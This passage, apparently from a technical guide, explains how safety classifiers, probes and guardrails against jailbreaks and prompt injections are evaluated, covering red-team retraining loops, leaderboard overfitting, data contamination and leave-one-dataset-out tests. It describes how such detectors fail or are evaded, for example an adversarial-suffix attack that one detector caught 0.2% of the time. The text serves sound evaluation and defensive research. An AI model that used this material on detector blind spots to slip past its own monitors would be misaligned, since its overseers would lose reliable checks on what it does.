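Checkervarty also retrained probes on conversations found by an automated red team. A language model received a description of the probe and wrote conversations designed to make the probe fail. A second model judged each conversation, and an attack counted as a success if the probe and the judge disagreed in the intended direction. Checkervarty kept the successes about which the judge was confident, filtered out those with the most telltale vocabulary, and paired each remaining conversation with a minimally edited version that had the opposite label. Checkervarty then trained a new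 probe on these pairs, all earlier finds and a starting set of 50 conversations. Each run had ten rounds of about 150 attempts per type of error.

The study measured its gains outside the loop, on evaluation conversations that neither the attackers nor the training process used. The attackers' falling success rate would be a natural measure of progress, but it comes from inside the loop. The table gives the mean AUROC over four attackers. The attackers knew the concept in every run, and in half of the runs they also had the paragraph describing the evaluation sets.

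| Probe and attackers' information | Start | After ten rounds | Final gain | Gain at each run's best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, concept only | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| High stakes, with description | 0.850 | 0.902 | 0.052 | 0.065 |
| Harm, concept only | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Harm, with description | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Instruction, concept only | 0.742 | 0.785 | 0.043 | 0.083 |
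| Instruction, with description | 0.742 | 0.867 | 0.125 | 0.146 |

The biggest gains came from the attackers who had the description, so for those runs the evaluation sets are not strictly unseen. The concept-only runs have less of this problem, but their gains are small. Even those runs used a development set from the same sources as the evaluation conversations to choose when to stop training. No red-teaming run ended with a higher score than the best data set that a language model had written from a prompt.

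The last column gives the gain a developer would report after picking the best round of each run by its evaluation score. For the high-stakes probe with concept-only attackers, that gain would be 0.053 instead of 0.009. Some of the difference may be real, since the average reached 0.887 after one round and then declined, but some is luck, and only a new test could separate the two.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, ran a similar loop on four language models and kept training, validation and testing separate. Three attack methods supplied the training examples, and a validation set ranked the candidate training recipes. X-Teaming, a different attack method that adapts over several turns of conversation, was not used in training. Its average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45% after the models were trained. The models are chatbots, not classifiers, but the result is good evidence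 that training on some attacks can protect against others.

Zheng and colleagues call the validation set "held-out", which is correct in that no model trained on it. But the researchers used it to choose among recipes, so its grade in a use record would be "tuned on". The record would also need to include whether anyone had looked at X-Teaming results while designing the procedure, since "unseen during training" rules out only one use of a test.

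### The best of fifty versions

Choosing the best-scoring version raises the score even if nobody reads a single failure. Suppose the company scores 50 versions on a suite of 500 independent messages, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.3 percentage points

Some versions will score 88% and others 92%, only because of which messages happen to be in the suite. If the scores are roughly normal and the versions make their errors independently, the highest of 50 scores will be, on average, 2.25 standard errors above the true rate. The top-scoring version should therefore score about 93%, which is 3 points above its true rate, even though it is no better than the rest.

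Versions of the same classifier usually share most of their training data and miss many of the same messages. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two versions, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *r*). For the old and new versions compared earlier, which disagreed on 35 of 500 messages, *r* was 0.56. The expected excess at different correlations, in percentage points, is:

| Versions compared | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.56 | *r* = 0.9 |
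|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions and falls with the square root of the number of independent messages. With 50,000 independent messages, the 3 points would shrink to 0.3. Altered copies of the same messages reduce the excess less. The company's 25,000 harmful variants counted as about 1,600 independent messages when ρ was 0.3. At a true-positive rate of 94%, the best of 50 versions with independent errors would then score 1.3 points too high, compared with 0.3 points if all the variants were independent.

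In practice, some versions are more accurate than others. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the same as the standard error. The best score will then be about 4.3 points above the average, and about half of that gap will reflect higher true accuracy. The company should still keep the winner, which is probably one of its better versions, but it shouldn't publish the winning score as an estimate of that version's accuracy.

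This calculation needs the number of versions the team scored, including the ones it threw away. That is a good reason for the use record to list every run, not only the runs that led to a decision.

### Building the next version from the last score

The calculation for 50 versions assumes that the team made them without looking at the scores. If each score influences the next version, the excess can grow much faster. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on a machine-learning competition's leaderboard, where competitors submit labels for a test set and see only their overall score.

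The attacker submits many random lists of labels and keeps those that score at least 50%. For each item, the attacker then picks the label that most of the kept lists give. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

With 500 items and 500 random lists, the best single list would score about 57% and the majority vote about 71%. Both would be right half the time on any other items. The excess over 50% grows in proportion to √(log *k*) for the best of *k* lists and to √*k* for the vote. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. That score rose well above chance, but accuracy on the other 8,000 labels did not.

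A team that combines its ten highest-scoring versions into one safety classifier does something similar to building one from random guesses, but it may read the improvement on the suite as evidence that combining them worked.

### The reusable holdout

A team can limit this effect by restricting what it learns from each run. Dwork and colleagues describe an algorithm for the purpose, which they call Thresholdout. The engineers have full access to one set of messages, and a program guards a second set. When they submit a version, the program does the following:

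1. It scores the version on both sets.
2. It compares the difference between the two scores with a limit, for example 2 points, after adding some random noise to the limit.
3. If the difference is below the limit, it returns the score on the open set, so the engineers learn only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the limit, it returns the score on the guarded set with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
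5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose a version scores 95% on the open set and 94% on the guarded one. The program will probably report 95%. If the next version scores 97% and 91%, the program will report a number near 91%, and the engineers will know that they have fitted the classifier too closely to the open messages. The noise hides the effect of any single guarded message, a property called differential privacy, so the engineers cannot gradually fit the classifier to the guarded set.

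The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true score until the budget runs out. This holds no matter how the engineers choose their versions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the guarded set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

The guarantee requires a very large guarded set. For 50 questions, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about five million messages for each unit of the budget, so a company with 500 guarded messages cannot rely on the guarantee. Formulas of this kind cover the worst case, though, and a smaller set may work well enough in practice.

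A second method by Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions and relies on most of the answers being the same. Suppose the engineers ask up to 50 times whether a new version passes a fixed mark, and the tester closes the test after the second "no". There are 1,276 possible sequences of answers, close to the 1,024 that ten unrestricted yes-or-no answers allow. If the final version then misses none of 520 messages, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1.9%, the same as after ten unrestricted answers. This arrangement is much more realistic for a small team.

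### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt set themselves an easier task, which is to report an accurate score for the best version so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. It scores the new version on the hidden set.
2. If the error rate is lower than the best published one by more than a fixed step, it publishes the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, it publishes the old best again.

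An engineer who makes a small change and gets a slightly luckier result sees the same number as before, so they cannot use that luck to guide the next change. With high probability, the published number is close to the true error rate of the best version submitted so far. The number of submissions is unlimited, and the possible gap between the two rates grows only with its logarithm.

Again, the theorem is of little use for small suites. For 50 versions and 500 messages, the bound on the error is about 40 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 260,000 messages.

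A practical variant of the Ladder needs no fixed step. It compares the new version with the previous best message by message, and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. The new version in the earlier comparison improved on the old one by 3 points, with a standard error of 1.2, so the Ladder would publish its score. If it had caught only five more messages than the old one, with the same 35 disagreements, the improvement would have been 1 point and the Ladder would have repeated the old score. Blum and Hardt call this test mainly heuristic because it does not account for the repeated comparisons or the engineers' use of earlier scores, but it did hold up against their majority-vote attack.

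Later work found limits to the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. Inside a company, five engineers who each track their own best score and share what they learn are in effect one competitor with five accounts.

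Both algorithms also withhold the messages the classifier missed. Engineers have to read missed messages to repair a classifier, so they need an open suite in addition to the guarded one used for scoring.

### Evidence from competitions

The worst cases in these theorems seem to be rare. On Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, competitors see their scores on a public leaderboard throughout a competition, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and were surprised to find little evidence of substantial overfitting.

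Blum and Hardt saw the same in a competition to predict photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The leading entries had slightly worse public scores than final scores, whereas overfitting would produce the opposite. The difference was within the range of chance. When the researchers replaced Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder, the ranking hardly changed.

One explanation they suggest is that a competitor who uses the public score only to check whether a new entry is clearly better than the last one is following the Ladder's rule without knowing it. Correlation between entries also helps, because the best entries in the photograph competition failed on roughly the same items, which leaves less room for one to win by luck.

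There are exceptions. In a competition to find signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, uses the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit to the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores, although a gap can also arise because one set happens to contain harder items.

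On balance, the evidence suggests that a team that has run a large hidden benchmark many times, but has seen only total scores, has probably not inflated its result by much.

### Small suites with known failures

Unlike a Kaggle test set, a red-team suite is often small, or consists of many variants of a few hundred messages. Its users see the messages and the correct labels, which Kaggle hides. They also train on the failures, which Kaggle competitors can't do. The Kaggle studies measured how much people overfit when they see only scores, so they are weak evidence of how much a team overfits when it has the answers.

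Comparing the public and private leaderboards also has the weakness of any random split. Kaggle's organisers usually divide one collection of data into a public and a private part, so similar scores on the two show only that a model works on more data from the same collection.

Some arithmetic shows how training on failures changes the optimism. Suppose the company's classifier correctly labels 450 of 500 independent messages that it has never met before, so that 90% is a fair estimate of its accuracy. The engineers add the 50 failures to the training data. The new version gets 45 of them right and makes no new mistakes, which brings the score to 99%. On new messages of the same kind, the training repairs only 30% of the failures, and the true accuracy rises to 93%. In general,

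optimism = original failure rate × (share of failures repaired on the suite − share repaired on new messages)

which here is 10% × (0.9 − 0.3), or 6 percentage points. That is twice the excess from choosing the best of 50 independent versions, and it took only one round of training.

This formula does not include the standard error, so a larger suite does not automatically reduce the optimism. With 50,000 messages and the same two shares, the optimism would still be 6 points, while the excess from choosing among 50 versions would be only 0.3 points. A larger suite might still help, because a classifier can learn more from 5,000 failures than from 50, which should raise the share repaired on new messages.

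The company needs that share more than any other number, but cannot get it from the suite. The share also varies widely. In Checkervarty's runs with a description of the evaluation sets, the same procedure helped the instruction probe a great deal and the harm probe hardly at all.

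## Checking whether test data overlap with training data

To count the failures its training fixes on new messages, the company needs messages that are new to the classifier. Suppose it downloads a public collection of 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages. The use record has no entry for this collection, so nobody knowingly tuned on it. But the company's training data came from dozens of places, and some may have contained the same messages, rewordings of them, or other messages by the same writers. Sealing a test set from the start prevents copying, but it doesn't keep other messages by the same writers out of the training data.

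| What the two sets share | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identical items | Search for matching text | Reworded or altered copies |
| Near-duplicates | Measure shared character sequences, or similarity of meaning | Translations and free paraphrases, if the measure uses only spelling |
| Templates | Keep each template on one side of the split | Templates that nobody recorded |
| Source datasets | Leave out one whole dataset at a time | Datasets copied from one another |
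| Authors or generators | Test on items from other writers | Differences in difficulty |

### Identical items

The simplest check is to lowercase every message, remove punctuation and extra spaces, and look for exact matches. Developers of language models usually also search for shared sequences of words, which finds test items quoted inside longer documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source language models, describes a search of all the training data for 8-grams (sequences of eight consecutive words or word pieces) from 208 benchmarks. The search gives rare sequences more weight than common ones and requires a closer match for short items than for long ones. The most contaminated part of the data had matches in 0.026% of its documents. According to the report, the search cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

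The company should count the test messages that have a match in the training data. A low share of matching training documents is not very reassuring, because a thousand test messages among ten million training documents make up only 0.01% of the training data but could be the entire test. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. Olmo's developers had reported results on that test and have since fixed the error.

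Engineers can remove any matching test items and score the classifier again. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses this check on a method for selecting training text. Removing 163 test items that shared a 13-word sequence with the training data changed the method's advantage from 2.05 to 2.10 points, so copied items did not explain the advantage.

Robustness suites need an extra step because their operations change the text. If the training data contain a threat in plain spelling and the suite contains the same threat in look-alike letters, a search for matching text will not find the overlap. The engineers should record which base message each variant came from and compare the base messages. They need the same record for any training messages they altered.

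### Near-duplicates and paraphrases

To find messages that differ by a few characters, a program can cut each one into overlapping sequences of five characters and compare the two sets of sequences, *A* and *B*. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, use this measure to evaluate their company's detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get round a language model's safety training, and prompt injections are instructions planted in text that a model will read, to take control of it. Goehausen and Sousa treat prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more as near-duplicates and keep them on the same side of the train-test split. However, they use this split only as a diagnostic, and their main results come from an ordinary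 random split, which can put near-duplicates on both sides.

A few typing errors are enough to make the measure miss a copied message. A message of 100 characters has 96 five-character sequences. Changing one letter in the middle replaces five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.90. Three such changes, spaced far enough apart, reduce this to 81 of 111, or 0.73. If a suite has typing errors in 20% of its words, most of its copied messages will therefore fall below a cut-off of 0.8.

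Finding paraphrases requires comparing texts by meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues picked out likely matches using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and then used a language model to check whether each pair posed the same problem. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, had at least one duplicate of this kind in Olmo 3's training data, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for competitive programmers. They then ran several published decontamination procedures on these duplicates, and the best procedure removed 6.5% of them.

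They also trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. Even at the natural rate of about four duplicates in 10,000 training examples, reworded duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points on the half that had not been duplicated. Training on texts that were similar only in topic had almost no effect. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, although the one used as a control for MuSR was so hard that the model scored close to chance on it.

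This makes deleting the matches and scoring again a less effective remedy, because training on the matches may also have raised the score on the remaining items. The experiments tested language models on reasoning problems, and the effect on a safety classifier could be smaller or larger. But a company that finds copies of 100 of its 1,000 test messages in its training data should not assume that the score on the other 900 is unaffected.

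### Shared templates

Many attack datasets reuse the same frame for different requests, or the same request in different frames. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of classifiers that judge whether a language model's reply is harmful, collected replies from 16 models to every question, so each question appears up to 16 times, and again for each attack technique. A random split would put the same question in both the training and the test data, and the classifier could learn which questions tend to get harmful replies instead of judging the replies. To prevent this, the study keeps all rows with the same question on one side of the split. *DriftNet* (2026), on prompt injection against AI agents, also uses a split with no task templates shared between training and test data.

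Grouping by template doesn't always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in language models' reasoning and compared an ordinary split with one that kept all variants of a problem together. For all five models, AUROC differed by at most 0.003 between the two splits. The probes were already close to perfect, which left little room for a difference. The comparison is easy for any team to run.

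A better design shows which kind of overlap matters. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a study of attacks that try to extract confidential text from a language model, uses four test sets:

| | Content seen in training | New content |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack templates seen in training** | Familiar test | New content only |
| **New attack templates** | New templates only | Both new |

If a detector's score drops in the bottom row but not in the right-hand column, the detector relies on the templates. All of these splits require a record of each item's template. Where there is no record, the engineers have to infer the template from shared wording, and they will miss some.

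### Leaving out a whole dataset

Even with new templates, test items may come from the same dataset as the training items. This is common in work on safety classifiers. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), for example, uses the same four datasets for training and testing.

Many datasets come with an official test split, but it usually comes from the same source as the training data. Some researchers also combine the official splits. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) pools the training and test parts of deepset, a popular set of prompt injections, before making its own split. That is legitimate within the study, but anyone who later tested the resulting classifier on deepset's official test split would probably be using prompts that had been used to develop it.

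Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a shared source can inflate a score. The study combined 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious: harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information. The classifiers were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. Fomin tested them in three ways:

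- Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts and divides them into five parts, then trains on four and tests on the fifth, in turn.
- The official test splits, which six of the datasets have, contain prompts outside the training data but from the same datasets.
- Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on every dataset except one and tests on that one, in turn. Fomin merged two very similar datasets, so there were 17 rounds.

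For probes on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test splits, but 0.912 with whole datasets left out. In terms of the pairs that AUROC counts, the probes ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one about 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and about 9% of the time on unfamiliar datasets. The other three language models gave similar results:

| Language model | Cross-validation | Whole dataset left out | Reported gap, in points |
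|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The gap also varies between datasets. For the Llama probe, accuracy on the six datasets with official test splits was:

| Dataset | Official test split | Whole dataset left out | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
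| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The deepset split has only 116 prompts and a standard error of 3.7 points, so its gap could easily be due to chance. Except for safeguard's, the other gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

The AUROC of 0.912 pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives consistently lower scores than the rest, the pooled AUROC falls even though that probe ranks its own prompts well. The accuracies all use a threshold of 0.5, while the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. Some of the gap is therefore due to a badly placed threshold rather than a failure to tell attacks from harmless prompts. A deployed classifier would have the same problem, since its builders have to choose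 a threshold before they see the new traffic.

Leaving out a dataset removes its overlap with the training data only if the other datasets are unrelated to it, and some are related. *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that the prompts in BeaverTails, a standard test set, came from other safety datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset. When the dataset containing one copy is left out, the other copy stays in the training data. Removing these duplicates would probably widen the gap. Datasets can also resemble each other without sharing any prompts. For example, the probes caught 71.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when the two datasets were left out one at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out together.

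A test dataset may also be in the pretraining data of the language model underneath the probe, even if it was left out of the probe's training. Goehausen and Sousa think the best-known prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of every modern language model.

### Features that identify the dataset

Fomin explains that six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. One of the harmless datasets consists of business emails from the energy company Enron. A probe that learns to recognise the format of those emails can label all of them correctly without learning to detect attacks. This works perfectly in cross-validation because Enron emails appear in both the training and the test data. When Fomin left them out of training, the probe flagged 17% of them as malicious.

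Recognising which dataset a prompt came from is easy. A separate classifier trained to do this was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. The gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, so single-label datasets do not fully explain it.

To find out which features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once, which people can interpret more easily than raw activations. A linear probe gives each feature *j* a weight. Let *w*<sub>j</sub> be its weight when the probe trains on all the datasets, and *w*<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The feature's coefficient retention is

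*r*<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> ( *w*<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / *w*<sub>j</sub> )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. Leaving out one particular dataset lowers the weight to 0.1, while leaving out any other lowers it only to about 1.9. The feature's retention is 0.05, so almost all of its weight depended on that one dataset. A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever dataset is left out. A negative retention means that the weight changes sign when a dataset is removed, so a feature that counted as evidence of an attack now counts as evidence against one, or the reverse.

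Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama probe were shortcuts (28%), as were 44% of those in the Gemma probe. The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama figure from 14% to 56%. Simpler checks would miss many of the shortcuts, because six of the 14 were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones and so looked like good signs of an attack. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset.

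Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Engineers can use the measure to identify which features to distrust when they explain a decision, but deleting those features does not make the classifier work better on unfamiliar data.

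Fomin also tried seven remedies, most of them standard methods for making a classifier work on unfamiliar data:

| Remedy | Change in leave-one-dataset-out result, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
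| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero (Gemma probe) | +0.7 |

Removing directions did the most harm. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the harm came from the particular directions chosen. Detection rose by 21 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34 points on a set of attacks against AI agents. Fomin infers that the information identifying a dataset partly overlaps with the information identifying an attack, so removing one damages the other. Fomin did not try every setting of these methods, and a better-tuned version might do more. For now, leave-one-dataset-out testing can reveal the problem, but similar methods are unlikely to fix it quickly.

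### Shared authors and generators

The people or programs that write a dataset leave patterns in it that a classifier can learn. In an early version of the data for *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the attacks were single sentences of about 20 words and the harmless items were documents of about 120 words, so a classifier reached near-perfect accuracy from length alone. The researchers fixed this by inserting each attack into the middle of a harmless document. A quick check for this problem is to train a classifier on only length, or another trivial feature, and measure its accuracy.

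Subtler faults show up only when a detector is tested on data from other sources. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained prompt-injection detectors on a dataset that kept all prompts derived from the same seed on one side of the split. On the held-out part, one detector had an F1 score above 0.98, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But it flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics that they had taken from public sources.

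The usual remedy for false alarms is to also train the classifier on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the researchers' own harmless prompts, but most of those on the public prompts remained, and adding more examples of the same kind did not help. Testing only on the researchers' own prompts would have made the problem look solved.

Shire and Kim compared prompts from different sources with and without the surface structure of an attack. The structure had the largest effect, whatever the source, and the source had a smaller effect of its own. The public prompts were harder as well as unfamiliar, so it is difficult to tell how much of a fall in the score comes from the change of source.

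### A fall from 91% to 34%

That difficulty is greater in a study that many readers would take as proof of contamination. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen requests to a language model, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts Young wrote for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the model may have been trained on the public prompts.

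The prompt counts need checking first. The study's table of sources lists 145 new prompts, 200 from JailbreakBench, 500 from TrustAIRLab, 200 from jackhhao and 500 from OpenAssistant. These add up to 1,545, not the stated 1,445. The harmful prompts add up to the stated 935, but the harmless ones add up to 610 instead of the stated 510. The study's counts by category fit a total of 1,445, so the error is probably in the table of sources.

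On those counts, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless (38%), but only 10 of the 145 new ones are (7%). A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will look much worse on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young reports each model's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts overall, which makes it possible to work out the harmful prompts separately. The only unknown is how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right, so the results are ranges:

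| Guardrail | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful only, public | Harmful only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop nearly disappears. The model catches about a fifth of harmful prompts regardless of their source. Qwen3Guard's drop is real and needs another explanation.

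Contamination may explain why the models did worse on the new prompts, but another possible explanation is that the new prompts are a different kind of attack. Many of the public prompts ask directly for something harmful or use well-known jailbreak techniques, while most of the new ones present the request as academic research or corporate security work. Across all the models, the error rate was 96.8% on the business-framed prompts and between 8.9% and 27.8% on the JailbreakBench categories. A guardrail that had not been trained on any of these datasets might well do worse on the new prompts too. Young also acknowledges writing attacks in styles that seemed likely to succeed.

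Some of the labels are debatable too. The prompts that a guardrail was supposed to block include requests for ordinary household safety information and a plea for leniency over a late return to a shop. Young reports very high agreement between annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but they were applying Young's definition of harm, and Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on a definition of its own.

Young concedes that the study cannot prove contamination. Young also recommends judging guardrails mainly by how small their gap is, which is bad advice on these data because Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap but caught only half of the harmful prompts and correctly passed only 66% of the harmless ones. A guardrail that flagged prompts at random would have no gap on harmful prompts.

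### Separating overlap from difficulty

What Young's study lacks is a measure of how hard the two sets are for a classifier that could not have seen either. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, supply the method, for language models. They take a group of reference models, score each on the benchmark under suspicion and on a comparable second benchmark, and fit a curve that predicts the first score from the second. If *S*<sub>D</sub> is the suspected model's score on the first benchmark, *S*<sub>ref</sub> its score on the second and *H* the curve, the unexplained excess is

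δ = *S*<sub>D</sub> − *H*(*S*<sub>ref</sub>)

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark. Reference models with that score get about 37% on the first, but this model gets 72%, which is 35 points higher. Comparing 60% directly with 72% would have shown a gap of only 12 points. For a similar reason, image researchers match corruptions by difficulty.

The company can do the same with its suite and the public collection. Suppose its classifier gets 95% on the suite and 80% on the collection, and it has three reference classifiers:

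| Classifier | Public collection | Company's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 70% | 80% |
| Reference 2 | 76% | 86% |
| Reference 3 | 82% | 92% |
| The company's classifier | 80% | 95% |

Every reference classifier scores about 10 points higher on the suite than on the collection, so a classifier that gets 80% on the collection should get about 90% on the suite. The company's classifier gets 80% on the collection and 95% on the suite, which is 5 points more than the difference in difficulty explains. With 1,000 independent messages in each set, this excess has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, and more once the company allows for having only three reference classifiers.

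The excess includes the effect of anything that helped this classifier on the suite but did not help the references, such as copied messages, training on failures or a threshold chosen to suit the suite. Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by this effect because a search of the training data would miss some of the causes. The choice of second benchmark helps narrow down the cause. An excess over reworded versions of the same items suggests that the model has memorised their wording, while an excess over new items made in the same way suggests that it has learned particular items. If the excess appears only against a different dataset for the same task, the model may have learned patterns specific to the first dataset. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates can raise scores on new items from the same benchmark just as much, which is a reason to include a different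 dataset.

The reference classifiers are the weak point. *Excess Separability* (2026), a proposal for detecting contamination from a model's activations, notes that a correction for difficulty assumes the reference models are uncontaminated, the same kind of assumption the test is meant to check. Dekoninck and colleagues reply that contaminated references will make their test miss some contaminated models but won't make it flag more clean ones.

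A company can do better than that, because classifiers are much cheaper to train than language models. It can build its reference classifiers from language models released before either set was written, and train them on data it has checked for messages from both sets. It can also include a classifier that only counts words, which has no pretraining, so the engineers know all the data it was trained on. This shouldn't be the only reference, though, since messages that are hard to classify by counting words may be easy for a large model.

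The engineers can use the split between 10 points and 5 to see how much of the gap comes from an easy suite and how much from the way they used it, but the split does not change what the company can claim. If the public collection resembles the messages the claim covers, the suite's estimate is too high by the full 15 points, and the company should report 80%.

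## Checking whether test perturbations resemble training perturbations

Suppose the company now finds 1,000 base messages that share no wording, templates, sources or authors with its training data, and alters them with the same ten operations as before. The classifier has already seen these operations in training. If it learned from look-alike letters to treat "k1ll" as "kill", it may well treat "b0mb" as "bomb" in a new message. A high score would therefore be weak evidence about how it would handle an eleventh operation.

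*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a detector's catch rate can depend on whether its reference data include the kind of attack being tested. The detector, MTK, looks for jailbreaks by comparing a language model's internal activity on a new prompt with its activity on 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. One attack, SAA, puts a harmful request into a template and adds a string of characters chosen to make the model comply. With Llama 3 as the language model and a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, MTK caught 0.2% of the SAA prompts. Replacing 200 of the malicious reference prompts with SAA prompts from outside the test set raised the rate to 100%, while replacing the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts left it at 0.2%.

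The test prompts mostly repeat one request with different strings, so they are less varied than you might expect from their number. The replacement that improved SAA detection also lowered average detection of the other eleven attacks from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral as the language model, the same replacement made detection worse for SAA and much worse for everything else. Still, the Llama 3 result shows that a test made entirely of new prompts can give a detection rate of 0.2% or 100%, depending on whether the detector's training data included the attack. Leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't prevent this, since two unrelated datasets can contain the same attacks.

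### ImageNet-C and its validation operations

Image researchers met this problem first. The designers of ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich, warn that fitting a network to the benchmark's operations would lead researchers to overestimate its robustness. This is the reason for their rule against training on those operations. They also supply one extra operation per group, so that researchers can compare versions during development without touching the test:

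| Group | Test operations, five severities each | Validation operation |
|---|---|---|
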